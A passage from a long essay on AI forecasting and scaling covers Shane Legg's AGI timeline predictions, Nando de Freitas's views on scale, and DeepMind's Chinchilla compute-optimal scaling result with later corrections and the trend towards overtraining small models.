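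Greene (2022) was the most pessimistic about timing, guessing in *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published in June, that AGI would arrive in the early to middle 2100s and would need an entirely new approach to machine learning. The argument gave little support for such a distant date, because researchers could take a century to find a missing concept or find it the following year. LeCun declined to guess a date for that reason.

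### Doubts among his colleagues

Some of de Freitas's colleagues at DeepMind were also unconvinced. Murray Shanahan, whom Marcus quotes, saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation. Shanahan had also published examples of Flamingo's mistakes.

MIT Technology Review asked two of Gato's authors whether the system was a step towards AGI. Jackie Kay tried to avoid such predictions, comparing them to predicting the stock market. Scott Reed, the paper's first author, said most people in machine learning would avoid answering, but added, "hopefully we get there someday". Neither rejected de Freitas's view, and employees may be careful with reporters. But his tweets are poor evidence of what even the Gato team believed, let alone DeepMind as a whole. They show that, six months before ChatGPT, a senior researcher there could believe in scale as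 firmly as anyone at OpenAI and say so in public.

### De Freitas at Microsoft

De Freitas later left for Microsoft. By January 2025 he was a vice president at Microsoft AI, the division run by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and worked on models that interpret images or generate films and games. In Microsoft AI's profile *Nando de Freitas* (2025), he said he had started training neural networks more than 30 years earlier because he wanted to know how brains work and what intelligence is. He called AI "the most transformative thing that humanity has experienced since language". The profile does not discuss whether scale is enough.

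His new employer, Microsoft AI, has since taken a position much like his earlier one. In a June 2026 keynote, published as *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), it told software developers that "intelligence is now a function of compute" and that the scaling laws were holding. It expected the compute used for the most advanced models to grow another thousandfold within a few years. Microsoft sells computing power, so it has an interest in that message, and the keynote is not evidence of what de Freitas himself now thinks.

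## Shane Legg's forecast of AGI around 2028

Unlike de Freitas, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a date for AGI. He had been giving one since before the company existed, and large language models hardly changed his forecast.

Legg set out the forecast in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from December 2009, when he was doing neuroscience research at University College London. He wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. This time he tried to put probabilities on his beliefs. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the average was 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90 per cent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

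A year later he traced the prediction back to 1999 and described his distribution as log-normal. On 31 December 2011 he left the prediction unchanged again, "under the assumption that nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". In the October 2023 podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Patel that he first formed these beliefs around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Both dates come from memory, but the probabilities have been on record since 2009.

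Few people who predicted AGI had been so precise. *AI timeline predictions*, a review of 257 AI predictions made since Alan Turing's time, found only 95 that could be read as dates for human-level AI, and very few of those included a clear probability.

### Mode, median and mean

The mode of a distribution is its most likely value. The median has half the probability on each side. The mean is the average of the values, weighted by probability. In a forecast of when something will happen, a small chance of a very long wait can raise the mean a lot while barely changing the median.

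In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. The wait can never be negative, and there is a long tail of late dates. If the bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

Multiplying the mode by the square of the mean gets rid of σ and leaves the cube of the median.

Legg did not say from which year he counted. If he counted from the start of 2010, just after the blog post, the mode is 15 years and the mean is 18. The median is then the cube root of 15 × 18², or about 17 years, which gives 2027. Counting from 2000 or 2012 instead moves the median by less than a month. The 2028 date is the mean. On this curve, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 was about 63 per cent.

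The curve puts 89 per cent of the probability between the start of 2018 and the end of 2036, close to the 90 per cent Legg gave in the blog post. It agrees less well with his answers in a 2011 email interview about the risks of AI, which also assumed that no war or disaster would halt progress.

| Chance that human-level AI has arrived | Log-normal curve, counted from 2010 | Legg's answers in the 2011 interview |
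|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2021 | 2018 |
| 50 per cent | 2027 | 2028 |
| 90 per cent | 2036 | 2050 |

The middle dates are only a year apart, but Legg expressed much more uncertainty in the interview than the log-normal curve implies. On the curve, the probability of AGI by 2050 is over 99 per cent. He may have answered the interviewer in round numbers, or he may have meant the log-normal only as a rough description. Either way, his central date was much firmer than his view of how late AGI might arrive.

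Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the 2009 post, thought the range was too narrow and asked why Legg was so confident when most people with similar knowledge seemed to disagree with him. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that this was probably a biased sample. When Shulman told him that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum strongly disagreed, Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right". In the 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest threat to human existence this century.

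### Computing power and the brain

In the 2009 post, Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and predicted that they would reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. Frontier, an American supercomputer, was the first to do so on the standard test, in 2022. Legg concluded in the post that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

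Legg looked to the brain, which he thought had "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Like Hassabis, he was encouraged by evidence of reinforcement learning there, and leading experts told him they already had a good idea of how it worked. He did not expect neuroscientists to explain the cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception and thought, any time soon. But he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for it within ten years, perhaps from deep belief networks, which are layered neural networks that learn to generate data resembling their training examples.

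Two months earlier, he had described where this might lead in a London talk on Halloween. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported that the talk's last slide described a world where desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms of the deep belief kind and would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would be building brain-like systems, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. The nightmare was that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

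As a sign of progress, Legg showed a program called MC-AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man without built-in strategies for either. When asked in the 2011 interview to name a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, he chose a machine that could learn a wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's Atari program soon managed the learning, but transfer was harder. More than a decade after the interview, training on other games did not help Gato with Boxing.

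Legg gave probabilities for human-level AGI by any method. When he guessed at a method, it was brain-like learning from perception and reward, not language models. His early date is therefore not evidence that he or DeepMind should have foreseen GPT-3.

The blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* objected to Legg's forecast at the time, arguing that human intelligence is not algorithmic. On that view, engineers would have no working template to copy, and inventing something without one usually takes longer. The claim about human intelligence is doubtful, and the post did little to support it. But language model developers worked without a detailed copy of the brain, and this does not seem to have slowed them down much.

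### The argument from data

In 2023 Legg explained his reasoning to Patel in terms that suit language models much better. Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms that could use more of both would then become more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find some. Better algorithms would in turn make data and computers more valuable and attract more investment. He also worked out that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to start unlocking AGI.

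In the 2009 post, Legg made the argument about computing power and wrote that faster computers would make it easier to find good algorithms. He did not mention a growing supply of data or the comparison with a human lifetime. He may well have had both in mind and left them out of a short yearly review, but he gave his later account eleven months after ChatGPT, when it was well known that enormous amounts of text had worked.

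The comparison with a lifetime is also a loose guide to timing. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 80 years takes in about 600 million words. By 2020, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, hundreds of times as much text. If everything the person sees counts too, the lifetime total is far larger and hard to compare with text. It is also unclear from the argument why AGI should follow within eight years of passing the lifetime total rather than thirty.

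Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis is better early evidence that he took prediction seriously. Patel pointed out that it had suggested measuring intelligence by a compression test in which a system fills in words missing from a text, which is nearly the task language models train on. Legg replied that recent progress was "very aligned" with the thesis, and explained why with AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent by his former supervisor Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts with a perfect predictor of sequences, which no real computer could run, and adds search and a reward. Anyone who could build a very good approximation of the predictor would have solved much of the problem.

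This gave Legg a reason to value text prediction that Hassabis, who was concerned about grounding, did not have. But the theory cannot show that a transformer is a good enough approximation, and AIXI still needs the search and the reward. In 2023, Legg did not think existing models were enough either. He wanted them to have something like human episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day, and thought this would require a change in design. He also thought a model would have to search through possibilities, as AlphaGo did, to create something more than a blend of its training data. Even so, he saw no "big blockers". Before ChatGPT, he had suspected that reinforcement learning would need other methods alongside it.

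### The "proto-AGI" due by 2019

In the post of 31 December 2011, Legg also said he expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all of them learned rather than programmed in. It would be able to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

At the end of 2019, researchers had a separate system for each of these abilities. Neural networks could recognise objects and transcribe speech, GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, and reinforcement learning had taught simulated bodies to walk. Gato, the closest to a single system with all of these abilities, came almost two and a half years after the deadline. It could not handle sound and usually needed further training for new tasks.

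Legg was wrong about the date, though he described what DeepMind later built remarkably well. It seems plausible that a laboratory could have built such a system by 2019, at least one as small as Gato, if it had tried hard enough. But Legg predicted that the system would exist by then, and he helped run a laboratory that could have built it.

### From "2030-ish" to minimal AGI

Legg's last well-documented forecast before ChatGPT came in February 2022, on DeepMind's podcast. In the excerpts quoted in *DeepMind*, he said he had always felt there was about a 50-50 chance of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish", and that this still seemed reasonable. He said that if AGI did not arrive within a decade, it might take about three. He also remembered that ten or twelve years earlier, people in the field, including some who later applied for jobs at DeepMind, would roll their eyes at the idea and walk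 away.

DeepMind had finished training Gopher more than a year before Legg made this forecast, but his date was, if anything, slightly later than the one on his blog. He based it on the previous ten years of progress as a whole and did not mention language models in this passage.

By October 2023 he was telling Patel that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. This is much more concrete than the definition of intelligence in his thesis, which scored an agent π by how well it would do in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

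intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate K in general, and its value depends on the programming language used. Legg told Patel that since the choice of language was open, it was natural to favour environments like the one people live in and to use human intelligence as the point of reference.

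Legg divided AGI into levels in a December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode with Hannah Fry, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. Minimal AGI can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do, the definition he had given Patel. Full AGI can do everything human minds have shown to be possible, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence is as general as AGI but goes far beyond human ability, and Legg said every exact definition he had tried for it had serious problems. He still gave minimal AGI a 50-50 chance of arriving by 2028, and expected full AGI three to six years after that arrival.

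Legg proposed testing for minimal AGI in two stages. A system would first take thousands of tests for which researchers know how people typically perform, and a single failure would rule it out. Then a team would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team could also examine the system's internals. If the team found no such task, Legg would accept the system as an AGI for practical purposes.

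Minimal AGI is harder to reach than its name suggests. That December, Legg said models still did badly at tasks such as learning on the job over a long period and judging which of two cars in a picture is really bigger when one is further away. He expected models to reach a professional standard or better in coding and mathematics while gaps like these remained. A system could therefore do some of the things he associates with full AGI before it qualified as minimal AGI.

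Legg told Fry that he often finds that people whose timelines differ from his expect much the same events but define AGI differently. He is partly responsible for the confusion, because he suggested the term to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the name for a field of study. People then began asking when AGI would arrive, before anyone in the group had settled what would count. A paper on nanotechnology and security had already used the term in 1997, but Legg and the others did not know about it.

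During 2026 other people's forecasts moved towards Legg's or past it, and a date that had once made his colleagues walk away became fairly ordinary. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis now expected AGI within two to three years. In March 2022 he had expected it in a decade or two. In September the company launched an institute to debate what should come after AGI, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, summed up its position as "AGI is close". By November Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, was collecting revised forecasts from many people, including Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030.

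### How much credit Legg deserves

Legg deserves credit for stating probabilities in public when the subject could damage a researcher's reputation, and for expecting the 2020s to be the important decade. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that AI researchers had been too cautious. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, had been even more cautious. This makes Legg's date look more sensible, though it cannot confirm it.

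Legg's forecast was less steady than it looks, because repeating the same odds as the date approaches amounts to a change of mind. Under his log-normal curve, AGI had a 44 per cent chance of arriving before the end of 2025. By his own definition, it had not arrived. With those years ruled out, the chance under the curve is only 34 per cent by the end of 2028 and does not reach 50 per cent until late 2030. When Legg said in December 2025 that the odds were 50-50 by 2028, he had to be more optimistic about the next three years than he had been in 2009. The progress of language models was a good reason for this, but he presented the forecast as the one already on his blog.

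It is harder to say whether he also made the target easier. In 2009 he wrote of "roughly human level AGI", and in 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term. His old posts do not settle whether he meant the abilities of a typical person or everything people can do, including the work of the best scientists. On the first reading, which his 2023 definition supports, minimal AGI is the same target under a new name. On the second, the date has slipped from 2028 to somewhere between 2031 and 2034. Legg also joked in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did, and a target this vague would have given them some reason to.

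Legg's view of what AGI would bring has changed more clearly. In the Halloween talk, he said that nearly human-level programs running on the fastest computers might suddenly become superintelligent. In 2025 he said that minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionise the world, because a typical person is no Mozart or Einstein. He still expected superintelligence eventually, but the event he now dates to 2028 is much less dramatic than the one he described in the talk.

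Even after 2028, it will be hard to tell whether 50 per cent was a good estimate, because a single outcome would also be consistent with 30 or 70 per cent. Legg told Patel he was sure someone would come to him in 2029 and say, "Shane, you were wrong."

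## Should extra computing power buy bigger models or more data?

Legg's argument for an early AGI relied on exponential growth in both computing power and data. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so a laboratory with more computing power still has to decide whether to train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on much more. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that DeepMind and its rivals had been making their models far too large.

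The 22 researchers worked at DeepMind, and several, including Jack Rae and Oriol Vinyals, had built Gopher, so they were correcting their own work as well as OpenAI's. The largest of GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing was about three times the size of the smallest, but their developers had trained each on about 300 billion tokens. This matched OpenAI's 2020 advice to use most of any extra compute to make models bigger.

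### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results in three ways.

First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they then found the run that had reached the lowest loss, and they fitted a curve to the model sizes of those runs.

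For the second method, the researchers fixed nine computing budgets and trained models of many sizes within each, giving the smaller models more text. The smallest models had too few parameters to learn much from all that text, and the largest used up the budget before they had trained on enough text. The loss was lowest at a size in between, which was the best size for that budget. The researchers then fitted a line through the nine best sizes and extended it to Gopher's budget, which was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine.

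Finally, they fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs and calculated the best size from it.

| Analysis | With ten times the compute, multiply the model by | and the text by |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each amount of compute | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best size for each fixed budget | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Formula for the loss | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's 2020 law | 5.4 | 1.9 |

The difference grows with the amount of compute. With a hundred times the compute, equal scaling makes both the model and the training text ten times larger, while OpenAI's law makes the model 29 times larger and the text only three and a half times larger.

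The team checked the result at a budget of 10²¹ operations. For that budget, OpenAI's law recommended a model of 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's first method recommended one of 2.9 billion. The team trained a model of roughly each size with the same settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They also repeated the second method on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

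For Gopher's computing budget, the three methods put the best model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher, and 20 became the usual rule of thumb.

### The formula

The third method used the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers chose to fit their results. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

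For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is 0.052 and the third is 0.251, so the predicted loss is 1.99. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and the predicted loss is 1.94. Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.031 to the predicted loss, but its extra training text reduces it by 0.088. The two models used similar amounts of training compute, 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla by the usual approximation.

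The formula also gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.99 for Megatron-Turing, which had three times as many parameters. By the formula, the improvement was this small because developers had increased model size but neglected training data. Someone who saw only how similarly the models performed could have concluded instead that further scaling would help little.

At the best size for a fixed budget, moving compute from text to parameters no longer helps. Making the model one per cent larger means using about one per cent less text. This lowers the second term by about α per cent and raises the third by about β per cent, so the two effects cancel when

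α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

For Chinchilla, the published values give 0.028 on the left side and 0.046 on the right, so by the paper's own formula, the model should have been even smaller and trained on more text. The paper's other two methods gave a different answer, and two years later outside researchers found out why.

### The error in the third fit

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the third method. DeepMind had not published the results of the individual runs, so in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of them from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They read each model's size and compute from its dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour.

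DeepMind's formula did not fit these points well. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained on about 20. The margins of error also seemed too narrow. DeepMind had put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

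There were two causes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the third term 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values. It was supposed to keep adjusting the constants until the error stopped falling, but DeepMind's researchers had averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers small enough for the program to stop early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed the averaging mistake.

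Besiroglu and colleagues ran the fit to the end, leaving out five runs with extremely little text, and obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The unrounded constants give predicted losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla is still ahead, but by about half as much as before. The best model for Gopher's compute budget now has about 72 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's size. The correction made DeepMind's practical advice more convincing because all three methods now led to it.

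But some conclusions from the published formula are effects of rounding. With the printed values, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would do slightly worse than Chinchilla. With DeepMind's unrounded values, the infinite model would do slightly better than Chinchilla, and with Epoch's values it would do better by a wider margin.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is also less certain for very large budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at or above 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's budget, their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

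### What Chinchilla did better

A fall in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 means that the typical probability of the correct token rises only from 13.6 to 14.4 per cent, but Chinchilla's test scores improved much more noticeably.

| Test, percentage correct | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exams in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Reading comprehension, high school | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
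| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 43.7 | 66.7 |
| TriviaQA, quiz questions | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| High-school mathematics | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| College mathematics | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Formal logic | 35.7 | 33.3 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and its average score already exceeded what forecasters had expected for June 2023. On TriviaQA it narrowly beat GPT-3, which Gopher had not done.

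The gains were largest in knowledge and reading, and much less consistent in mathematics and logic. Chinchilla did better than Gopher at school mathematics, though its scores were still low, and it did worse at formal logic and at a BIG-bench task on mathematical induction. The Gopher team's doubt that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in reasoning was therefore still reasonable in March 2022. Chinchilla was also trained on almost five times as much text as Gopher but did no better on everyday physics, where Hassabis had expected learning from text to fall short.

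The two models differed in more than size and amount of training text. DeepMind also made changes unrelated to the new rule: it used a better training algorithm for Chinchilla, stored its parameters more precisely and stopped converting exponents into ordinary digits. In a test on a model of 680 million parameters, the new training setup was clearly better than the old one, so some of Chinchilla's advantage must come from better engineering. The experiment with the models of about three and five billion parameters is cleaner evidence that the older model was the wrong size, though it used only about a six-hundredth of the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that training on more text makes it more likely that the training data includes test material, so they put less weight on how well Chinchilla predicted text than on exams such as MMLU.

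Training on more text did not make the model obviously safer or more dangerous. In 25,000 unprompted samples, Chinchilla's writing was about as abusive as Gopher's, and most of what both models wrote was harmless.

### Why OpenAI's law had favoured larger models

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes a model's parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, so that the model makes large changes early in training and fine adjustments at the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for runs of every length. A run that stopped a tenth of the way through never reached the fine adjustments, so the model performed worse than it could have with the same amount of text. DeepMind's researchers argued that this had made training on less text look ineffective and eventually led OpenAI to favour bigger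 models over more data. They also noted that most of OpenAI's models had been much smaller than their own.

The explanation about schedules turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), then changed one part of the method at a time. They used over 900 runs with models of up to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent for model size after each step. At 0.5, model and text grow equally, and a higher exponent favours larger models. OpenAI's own exponent was 0.88, or 0.73 after correcting for the size of its training batches.

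| Step | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with no gradual lowering | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This takes a small share of the computation in a large model but most of it in the smallest models, and OpenAI had left it out of its count. The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best training run for some small models, so these models needed extra text just to get past it. This made it look as if small budgets needed a lot of text and larger budgets needed hardly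 any more. The schedule that DeepMind had blamed changed the exponent by only 0.03.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) gave more weight to how OpenAI had counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embeddings, a table that assigns a list of numbers to every token in the vocabulary. A small network may have ten million parameters in this table and ten million elsewhere, so OpenAI would have counted only half of them. In a network of ten billion parameters, it would have counted almost all of them. The best model size therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did.

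To test this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial results for models of the sizes OpenAI had trained, and counted the parameters as OpenAI had. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, although the formula itself implies about 0.5. With five tiny real models, the exponent was 0.74 when they left the embeddings out of the count and 0.49 when they included them. They too found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

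The two papers disagree about how much each problem contributed, but all the problems they identify distorted the results for small models. OpenAI then extrapolated from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters to one of 175 billion. The curves in the 2020 paper looked extremely regular, which shows that a regular curve can still be misleading beyond the tested range. DeepMind's second method also relied on a long extrapolation, but DeepMind then trained a large model at the recommended size.

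### What the result meant for the argument about scale

Hassabis and de Freitas commented on the manuscript, as did Geoffrey Irving and Chris Dyer from the language team. The leaders of the debate at DeepMind therefore knew about the result by March 2022, about six weeks before de Freitas said that AGI was "all about scale".

Chinchilla was good evidence for scaling, because DeepMind had improved on Gopher in most tests with almost the same network design. But it did not support the cruder idea that bigger models are better. De Freitas listed both "bigger" and more compute-efficient models among the things still to be done, though these aims can conflict when the budget is fixed.

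It also made parameter counts a poor measure of progress. In the spring of 2022, Chinchilla outperformed GPT-3 despite having fewer parameters. By the corrected formula, a model of 47 billion parameters could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

More training compute still produced a better model, however. Google's PaLM, published soon after Chinchilla, had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute, and it beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a DeepMind blog post from April 2022, four of the Chinchilla researchers explained that their formula predicted this, but that a model with 140 billion parameters trained on three trillion tokens would have been a better use of PaLM's compute.

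The new rule made text scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated what different models would need to be the best use of their compute:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute compared with Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | the same |
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 3.7 trillion | 7 times |
| 280 billion (Gopher's size) | 5.9 trillion | 17 times |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 221 times |

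Hassabis's figure of fourteen trillion words for the whole internet is about 20 trillion tokens, at the 1.4 tokens per word that Kaplan and colleagues measured in their web text. That is slightly less than a trillion-parameter model would need. Even Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia more than three times. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the text was good, and called for more work on collecting good text. A shortage of human writing gave researchers such as Silver another reason to want agents that learn from their own experience.

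The result also meant that a strong model could run on much less computing power. At two operations per parameter, Gopher needed about 560 billion operations for each token it produced, while Chinchilla needed 140 billion and a quarter of the memory. These savings matter a great deal to a company that wants to offer a chatbot to millions of people. DeepMind built its chatbot Sparrow on Chinchilla, but in March it intended Chinchilla only for its own researchers, and wrote in the model card, "We will not make this model available publicly."

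### Why developers now train small models for longer

Chinchilla's rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute. It doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which can exceed the training compute if enough people use the model.

Suppose a company wants a model as good as Chinchilla but half the size. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would reach the same loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or just over 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30 per cent more compute, but producing each token would then take 70 billion fewer operations. These savings would make up for the extra training compute after the model had generated about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion answers of a thousand tokens each, which a popular chatbot can easily reach. By the same formula, a model below about 11 billion parameters could not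 match Chinchilla however much similar text it was trained on.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) generalized this calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They found that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than DeepMind's rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated how much the extra text would help at such extremes, so the saving in the example may be somewhat overstated.

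Developers have moved a long way in this direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Google did the same with its small Gemma models. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures for 257 models. Among models with 1 to 10 billion parameters that use all of them for every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, 52 times Chinchilla's ratio. For models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, the median was 210.

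Another reason to prefer small models is that developers increasingly let a model attempt the same problem many times. A small model is cheaper to run, so it can make more attempts for the same money. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that this makes it worthwhile to train small models for longer, even when the budget covers both training and use.

Researchers are still revising the formula. DeepMind's version adds the separate effects of model size and amount of text, so extra text lowers a small model's loss by exactly as much as a large one's. This is convenient but unlikely to be quite true. *Skaling* (2026) links the two effects, and with the computing power used for today's largest models, its best ratio of text to parameters differs from the original formula's by a factor of up to 100. Huang and colleagues also found that a formula linking the effects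 fitted their experimental results much better than one that adds them.

The shortage of text implied by DeepMind's rule has since become a practical problem. According to Huang and colleagues, the supply of good text now limits language model training more than compute does, and developers commonly train on their best sources several times. In their experiments with small models, training on the same text four times was equivalent to training once on between three and four times as much fresh text, but each further repetition helped less.

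## Could text, reward or scale alone have been enough?

By late 2026, language models could do far more than most of DeepMind's researchers had predicted in 2022. They could write and test large programs, and one of OpenAI's models had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

These successes do not show who at DeepMind was right, because the systems combine everything the researchers argued about. Developers train them to predict text and usually images, train them again with reward, and use much more compute than DeepMind used for Chinchilla. To attribute the successes to one ingredient, a researcher has to compare systems that differ in that ingredient and little else.

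### Text and the physical world

Hassabis had doubted that a machine could learn from text that a dropped glass will smash. By 2024 he accepted that he had underestimated text, but he still thinks a machine needs more than text to act in the world. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that large models would certainly be the key component of AGI, and that the only debate was whether they would be all of it (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). He guessed that AGI would need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as memory, long-term planning and learning after release.

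For planning, he wants a world model, a system that predicts how an environment will change and how actions would affect it. As an example of planning, he mentioned people who spend four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. A robot with a good world model could imagine several ways to do a task before moving. He sees video generators as a step towards such a model. A program that can produce ten or twenty seconds of realistic video has learned something about how liquids and objects behave, though he admitted that its physics is not completely accurate.

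The robot is a good example, but the degree is a weak one, because people write a great deal about which degrees lead to which jobs and a camera records almost none of it. A system that plans a career would probably learn more from text than from video.

In a 2026 talk, Raia Hadsell, now a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, argued more broadly that a large model trained on enough data from a complex system learns the system's underlying patterns. She considers this DeepMind's most important lesson, according to Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026). Language is one such system, as are weather, biology, simulated worlds and physical movement. She thinks it is wasteful for the field to give language almost all its attention.

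Hadsell's position is quite different from the one Hassabis held in 2010, when he expected a machine to start with perception and work up to concepts. She wants to repeat with other data what the language team did with text. She sees the success of language models as evidence that the method works, and would be surprised if it worked only on words.

DeepMind's robots give some idea of what language contributes. One model, a version of Google's Gemini tuned for spatial understanding, interprets the scene and plans. A second turns the camera picture and the plan into motor commands. To read a small gauge with Spot, a robot made by Boston Dynamics, the system had to magnify the dial and reason about what it showed. This suggests that a model that learned much from text is useful for controlling a robot, something Gato had mostly failed to show. But Gemini also learned from images and video,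 so these robots don't show how well text alone would have worked.

Data on movement is still scarce. Recording people as they steer robots by remote control is expensive and covers few tasks. DeepMind now also generates practice data with world models. The best known of these, Genie 3, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through for several minutes. Hadsell said that nobody can tell the simulated robot logs from the real ones. This is the company's account of its own work, and data can look real without being useful for training robots. A better measure would be how often a robot that practised in generated worlds succeeds in a real kitchen.

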